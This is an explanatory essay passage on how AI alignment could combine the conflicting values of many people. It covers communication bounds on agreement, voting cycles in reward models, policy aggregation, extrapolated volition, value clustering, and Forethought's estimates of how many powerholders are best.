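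The idea goes back to the economist Robert Aumann, who proved in 1976 that two rational people with the same initial beliefs cannot knowingly hold different estimates. A colleague's disagreement is itself evidence, so each keeps adjusting until the estimates match. Nayebi drops the assumption of shared initial beliefs and asks how much communication agreement then takes. Leaving out constant factors, the main results are:

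| Computing power | Procedure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Any | At least k × n² × log(1/ε) bits in the worst case |
| Unlimited | Nayebi's | At most k × n² × D + k³n⁷/(ε²δ²) messages |
| Limited | Nayebi's, based on sampling | At most a time exponential in n, k and D |
| Limited | Any of the same sampling type | At least a time exponential in D in the worst case |

If agents have unlimited computing power, the communication they need grows polynomially with their number. Going from 10 agents to 100 multiplies the n² lower bound by 100 and the n⁷ term by ten million. Polynomial growth can still be impractical for large groups. For eight billion people, n² bits is eight billion bits per person, or about 250 years of answering one yes-or-no question per second.

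The earlier *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) proves the lower bound by adding up the communication needed for every pair of agents. But the agents in the model broadcast their messages, and one broadcast might serve many pairs at once, so the n² figure may be too high.

The exponential results are less relevant to group size than they look. The bound that is exponential in n is an upper limit for one procedure, in which agents with limited computing power estimate one another's beliefs by sampling. A better procedure might finish much sooner. Even for two agents with the same initial beliefs and very loose standards of agreement, the limit in Nayebi's example is a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits.

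The exponential lower bound also holds with only two agents. If they disagree about a situation that comes up once in a million samples, they need about a million samples to notice. In the worst case, the rarest situations become exponentially rarer as D grows, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially. Nayebi concludes that oversight of AI systems should concentrate on the situations that matter most for safety, because nobody can check every situation.

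Nayebi also warns that encoding all human values would require an exponential amount of communication, because the amount needed is proportional to the number of objectives, which can be enormous. A list with a separate objective for every combination of 30 yes-or-no features would have more than a billion entries. Nayebi therefore recommends choosing a small set of values, and this advice applies to groups of any size.

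All the agents in the model estimate the same objectives and report their estimates honestly, like doctors who have seen different test results for one patient. But people can have conflicting preferences even when their estimates match. For example, two voters may agree on how many attacks a surveillance law would prevent and how many private messages it would expose, yet disagree about whether to pass it.

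Nayebi argues that if agreement is hard for ideal reasoners, it must be harder for real people, who make mistakes and sometimes mislead one another. That is plausible if everyone's estimates have to match. But a developer could ask each person for one report on each objective and then average the reports or hold a vote. The number of reports would grow in proportion to the number of people, and nobody would have to convince anyone else. The group would have a decision without having to agree, so Nayebi's bounds would not apply.

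### Why one score cannot represent a cycle

Voting avoids the cost of a long conversation, but it can produce majority cycles. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 people who rank three options. Suppose the options are three responses that a language model could give:

| People | Ranking |
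|---|---|
| 4 | ABC |
| 4 | ACB |
| 9 | BCA |
| 4 | CAB |
| 2 | CBA |

In pairwise votes on three responses, A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons like these, and it gives each response a single score. To match the majorities, A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that a reward model can represent majority preferences only if they contain no cycle like this one.

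Conitzer and colleagues point out that this kind of training assumes everyone's choices reflect one true reward, apart from noise. A standard reward model trained on the same number of comparisons for each pair would rank the responses by total wins, with C first at 25, B second at 24 and A third at 20. A language model trained hard enough to maximise the reward model's score would always give C, although a majority prefers B to C.

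Developers could instead train the language model to give a mixture of responses. The mixture can come from a game in which two systems each produce a response and a randomly chosen person picks the one they prefer. A Nash equilibrium of this game is a strategy that no rival can beat more than half the time. For the 23 people, the equilibrium strategy gives A 27% of the time, B 64% and C 9%. Against a rival that always gives C, it usually wins when it gives B and usually loses when it gives A, and it breaks exactly even overall. Voting theorists call this kind of mixture a maximal lottery.

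A mixture handles the cycle, but it doesn't generally protect minorities. *Statistical Impossibility* also shows that the equilibrium is a mixture only when there is no Condorcet winner. If 51% of people prefer one response to all others and 49% detest it, the system will give that response every time.

Cycles are rare in national elections, but that may be a poor guide to language models, which can write an unlimited number of responses. Researchers would have to measure how often cycles occur in the data that AI companies use, because they can't infer it from the elections or the theorem.

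Randomising is also more acceptable for some requests than others. Conitzer and colleagues suggest it could be fairer on controversial questions, because a system that always gives the same answer always leaves out the same considerations. But few people would want chance to determine whether a system reports them to the police. A voting rule could instead pick several winners, so that one response can list the main points of view.

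### Voting on how the system behaves

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose their aggregation rules openly, using findings from social choice theory. They expect this to make AI systems fairer, because more people's views would count, and more accurate on factual questions, because a varied group is less likely to overlook something. People may also be more willing to accept a system they helped shape.

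The main objection is that the choice of voting rule can determine the result. With the 23 people in the example, response C wins under the Borda count. Response A wins under instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes. Response B wins under ranked pairs, which drops the narrowest majority in the cycle. Someone who chooses among these respectable rules after seeing the votes can therefore make any of the responses win.

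A reward model trained on many people's judgements already combines them, so developers can't avoid this problem by refusing to choose a rule. Conitzer and colleagues call this form of aggregation opaque or flawed. If a developer announces a rule in advance, people can at least object before they know whom it favours. Different rules tend to give the same result when a large population clearly prefers one option.

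Deciding what people should vote on is hard. They can compare two responses, but an AI system acts in a huge number of situations. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, therefore considered votes on whole policies, which specify how likely the system is to take each action in each situation.

The simplest approach would be to add up everyone's rewards and choose the policy with the highest total, but the result depends on the scale each person uses. If Ana scores policies from 0 to 1 and Ben scores them from 0 to 10, Ben has ten times as much influence. Their behaviour wouldn't reveal the right scale, because multiplying all of Ben's scores by ten doesn't change which policy he likes best.

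Alamdari and colleagues scored a policy for each person by the share of all possible policies that the person likes less. They proved that, however many people there are, there is always a policy that each person prefers to at least 36.7% of the alternatives. The policies can be represented as points in a solid shape. For each person, a flat plane through a policy's point separates the policies they like more from those they like less. Any plane through the shape's centre of mass leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side, so the policy at the centre meets the guarantee for everyone. The 64% rule for majority voting relies on similar geometry.

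The guarantee is weak, because a person would usually prefer a policy picked at random to one that beats only 37% of the alternatives. A better rank can also come with a smaller benefit. Suppose 100 people each want the system to take a different one of 100 actions. The fairest policy takes each action 1% of the time, and it beats about 63% of all policies in each person's ranking. With two people who want different actions, the fairest policy beats only 50% of all policies, but each person gets what they want half the time.

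Some voting rules also become hard to compute. Finding the policy that the largest number of people rank first is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. Even finding a rough approximation is NP-hard. But an efficient algorithm can find a policy that comes close to maximising the lowest rank anyone gives it.

Alamdari and colleagues tested this idea in a simulation where a system could inspect only one of five warehouses at a time. Five agents each cared about one warehouse, and some used larger numbers than others to express how much they cared. When the system maximised the total reward, it almost ignored one agent. The Gini index, a measure of inequality that is zero when everyone does equally well, was 0.44 under that rule and 0.02 when the system maximised the lowest rank. The rank-based rule also did better in a second test with ten agents, though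 by a smaller margin. The experiments show that the method can prevent one person's scale from dominating, but groups of five and ten are too small to show how it would work for a whole society.

### What people would want if they knew more

Voting counts people's current opinions, including those based on mistakes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the risks of advanced AI, proposed that a powerful AI system should instead predict what people would want if they knew more, reasoned better and had become more like the people they wish to be. The system would act only where these idealised wishes broadly agree.

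The system could act despite one dissenter among eight billion people, because coherence doesn't require unanimity. But Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier to block an action than to authorise one, so a strong objection from a minority could outweigh mild support from a majority. Where people's wishes still conflicted, the system would leave the matter to them.

The proposal is most attractive for disagreements that rest on facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and better predictions could lead them to agree. The proposal would also avoid making the moral errors of one period permanent, whereas a system that followed public opinion in 1700 would have helped to preserve slavery.

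The approach depends on how far people's values would converge. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives several reasons to doubt that they would converge much. Most people now agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these are useful for almost any goal. Once technology can supply them in abundance, people will have to decide what to use them for. Someone who values pleasure above all might aim for a life of permanent bliss, which someone who values the satisfaction of preferences might find empty.

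Social pressure may also make people's values look more alike than they are. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. If people no longer needed one another's approval or cooperation, some of their agreement might disappear.

MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Their views may move much further apart with more reflection, just as two walkers who leave the same spot are close together after ten metres, whichever way they went, but may be far apart after a hundred miles. Advanced AI could let people reflect for the equivalent of millions of years, starting from different intuitions and with different AI advisers. That much reflection would remove many factual errors, but it could also make people's values diverge.

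Past moral progress is also weak evidence of convergence, in their view. People judge history by modern values, so a trend towards those values will look like progress. Even if the progress is real, its causes may not continue. Many oppressed groups won rights by protesting and organising, which chickens can't do, and future digital minds might be designed never to complain.

These arguments make convergence uncertain, but they do not show that idealised wishes would diverge completely. The image of walkers assumes that reflection does not lead people towards a common view. If some moral views are better supported than others, or if people share deep intuitions, their views could move closer together as they reflect. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider AI-assisted reflection a real but limited reason for optimism.

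Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI system would do nothing where people's wishes diverge. A defender can reply that this is a safe way to fail, but inaction would favour people who like things as they are, as it does when the Council of the European Union is deadlocked.

Choosing how to idealise people's values is a further problem. The same religious person might become more devout under one method of reflection and an atheist under another. Yudkowsky proposed extrapolating people's values in the way they would want, but they may disagree about that too. Nobody knows how to carry out the extrapolation, and Yudkowsky later wrote that it wasn't a suitable goal for the first advanced AI system.

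### Principles that opponents can accept

People may be able to accept the same rules without sharing the same values. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that developers should look for fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements, instead of trying to identify the true morality. Developers could look for principles that different traditions already share, as they do on many human rights. They could also use the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" and consider what rules people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society.

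Gabriel and his colleagues later tested a version of the veil of ignorance. Participants in a harvesting game chose a principle to guide an AI assistant that would help their group. Those who didn't know whether they would be well or badly placed were more likely to choose a principle that prioritized the worst-off. The game had clear winners and losers, so it is good evidence about sharing benefits, but it is less informative about abortion, where people who don't know their own place in society may still believe one answer is wrong.

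In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed aligning each AI system with standards suited to its social role, which the people it affects would negotiate. For example, a prosecutor and a defendant want opposite verdicts, but both can accept that the court interpreter should translate accurately and take no side. Similarly, people with opposed politics might agree on how an AI tutor or medical assistant should behave.

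The main objection to using widely acceptable principles is that they may be too vague to settle hard cases. In Anthropic's public consultation, the statements that failed to win support across both opinion groups were often the ones that ranked one value above another. Defining a narrow role for the system helps, because an AI interpreter, for example, seldom has to choose between liberty and equality. Defining the role helps less for a general-purpose assistant, which may be asked about almost anything.

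Someone also has to decide which objections are reasonable. If every objection counts, each person has a veto, and a large group will rarely agree on anything. Counting only reasonable objections gives great power to whoever defines "reasonable". The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) partly addresses this by judging each objection on its merits instead of counting the people who raise it. New difficulties then arise mainly when new members bring objections nobody had considered.

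### Different values for different groups

A developer could also use several sets of values instead of one. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that sorts people into groups while working out a common set of values for each group. It uses one set of numbers for how well each option serves each value, in the person's view, and another for how much weight the person gives each value. For example, two friends might both care about safety, but one might think it favours driving alone and the other sharing a car.

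The method works in repeated steps:

1. It links people whose values lie within a set tolerance of each other.
2. Each person moves part of the way towards the people they are linked to, while also being pulled towards their own original values. The pull is stronger for values they consider important.
3. The method checks the distances again, breaks links between people who are too far apart and adds links between people who have become close enough.
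4. The steps repeat until each connected group has settled on one set of values.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied this to 876 participants in a 2020 consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Earlier researchers had inferred the participants' values from the reasons they gave for their choices. A second test used average answers about religion, divorce and same-sex parents from 36 countries in the 2017 European Values Study. The number of groups depended heavily on the tolerance:

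| Tolerance, compared with distances between all pairs | Groups of Dutch participants | Groups of countries |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 45 | 11 |
| Median | 8 | 2 |
| Upper quartile | 3 | 1 |
| Largest distance | 1 | Not run |

The average distance between members' value weights was 0.08 with eight groups and 0.25 with everyone in one group. The groups wanted quite different policies. One ranked becoming a sustainable energy provider for the whole Netherlands first, and another ranked it last. When countries were split into two groups, one was more religious and consisted mainly of Eastern European countries together with Italy and Portugal, while the other was more permissive and mostly Western European.

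The researchers calculated the tolerances from the data and didn't ask people how far they would compromise, so the table can't show how many groups the public really falls into. Smaller groups also fit their members better, as expected, since a group of one would fit perfectly. At the strictest tolerance, the 45 groups were one large group and many small ones, often with a single member.

The method may also move people further than they would accept, because it links them by their values at each step rather than the values they started with. Suppose five people start at 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16 on a scale, and nobody tolerates a gap of more than 5. Each neighbouring pair is close enough to link, so all five could settle at 8, which is too far from where the people at both ends started. Adding people could therefore reduce the number of groups by filling the gaps between camps, or increase it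 by adding people with unusual values. Neither test varied the number of participants to see which happens.

Separate values work best when one group's choices have little effect on another. A chatbot can discuss religion differently with different users, but everyone has a stake in whether it helps one of them make a weapon. Even the Dutch municipality has to decide where to build its wind farms. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that different areas could adopt different policies if people with similar values live near one another. Values surveys give some reason to doubt that they do, since most disagreement is between people in the same country. An AI system that applied each country's average values to everyone in it would still misrepresent many people.

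### The value of including people who disagree

Each of these proposals treats disagreement as a problem to overcome or work around, but Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* considers how it could be useful. For a scenario in which AI has concentrated power, the essay estimates that the future would go best if between 10,000 and a million people held that power, provided they differed from one another about as much as randomly chosen people do today.

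One of its models has three types of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" have the correct values and want to use the resources of distant space to promote them. "Rivals" want the same resources for incompatible purposes. Everyone else is "easygoing" and cares mostly about what happens closer to home. An auction divides the distant resources between bodhisattvas and rivals, and the value of the future depends on the bodhisattvas' share.

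If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, a small group will probably include neither. Adding people increases the chance of including at least one bodhisattva. Once the group is large enough to have several of each type, more people make the bodhisattvas' share more predictable, but its average stays at one half. Forethought also considers "destroyers", any one of whom could ruin everything. The table works out the model with and without them, assuming for illustration that one person in 100,000 is a destroyer:

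| Powerholders | Expected share of possible value, no destroyers | Expected share with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1 million | 50% | below 0.01% |

Assuming no destroyers, and using a wide range of guesses about how rare bodhisattvas are, Forethought expects the benefits to keep growing until there are between 100,000 and a million powerholders. Including destroyers lowers the best number to about 10,000. Forethought gives that risk less weight because it doubts that one person could destroy so much, and others would probably see the danger and prevent it.

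A second argument is that larger groups have more reason to jointly fund causes that everyone values a little. Suppose each person gets one unit of benefit from spending a euro on their own projects and only a thousandth of a unit from a euro spent on a shared cause. A deal in which everybody gives one euro to the cause benefits them all if more than 1,000 people take part. Forethought guesses that people value such causes anywhere from about as much as their own projects to a millionth as much. If so, increasing the number of powerholders would make more of these deals worthwhile, up to about a million powerholders.

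Growth had the opposite effect on the households around the lake, which had a veto and could pretend not to care. People face a similar temptation here, because each does better by keeping their own euro while everyone else pays. Forethought assumes that a government or a binding agreement can solve this problem. Without one, adding people could make the deals both more valuable and less likely.

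Forethought's third argument is that people reflect better when they have to deal with equals who disagree. A dictator surrounded by flatterers may never hear a serious objection, but a few dozen independent powerholders could challenge one another. A larger group may also include someone with a rare moral insight who can persuade the others. Forethought thinks these benefits level off at about 10,000 people, because a group that size would probably include someone willing to have AI systems investigate every known moral view.

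The estimates rest on very uncertain guesses. Forethought's figure for bodhisattvas, for example, ranges from one person in four to one in a million. The models also assume that there is a correct morality, that under it value always rises in proportion to resources, and that people with different values can trade peacefully. Forethought accepts that the results are very sensitive to such assumptions and suspects that the best number is higher than the models' estimates. The models also leave out the unfairness of letting 10,000 people decide for billions.

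Trade may matter even if people's values never converge. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that an excellent future is most likely if some people reach roughly the right values and trade with the rest. An AI system that averaged everyone's values could prevent such trade. If one person in 10,000 has an important moral insight, it would have a weight of 0.01% in the average, but by bargaining, that person could obtain resources that few others want.

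The number of powerholders matters less if they think alike. Forethought points out that a small group that seizes power would probably consist of people with similar backgrounds, such as employees of one AI company. Ten thousand such people could have less varied moral views than a hundred people chosen at random from around the world.
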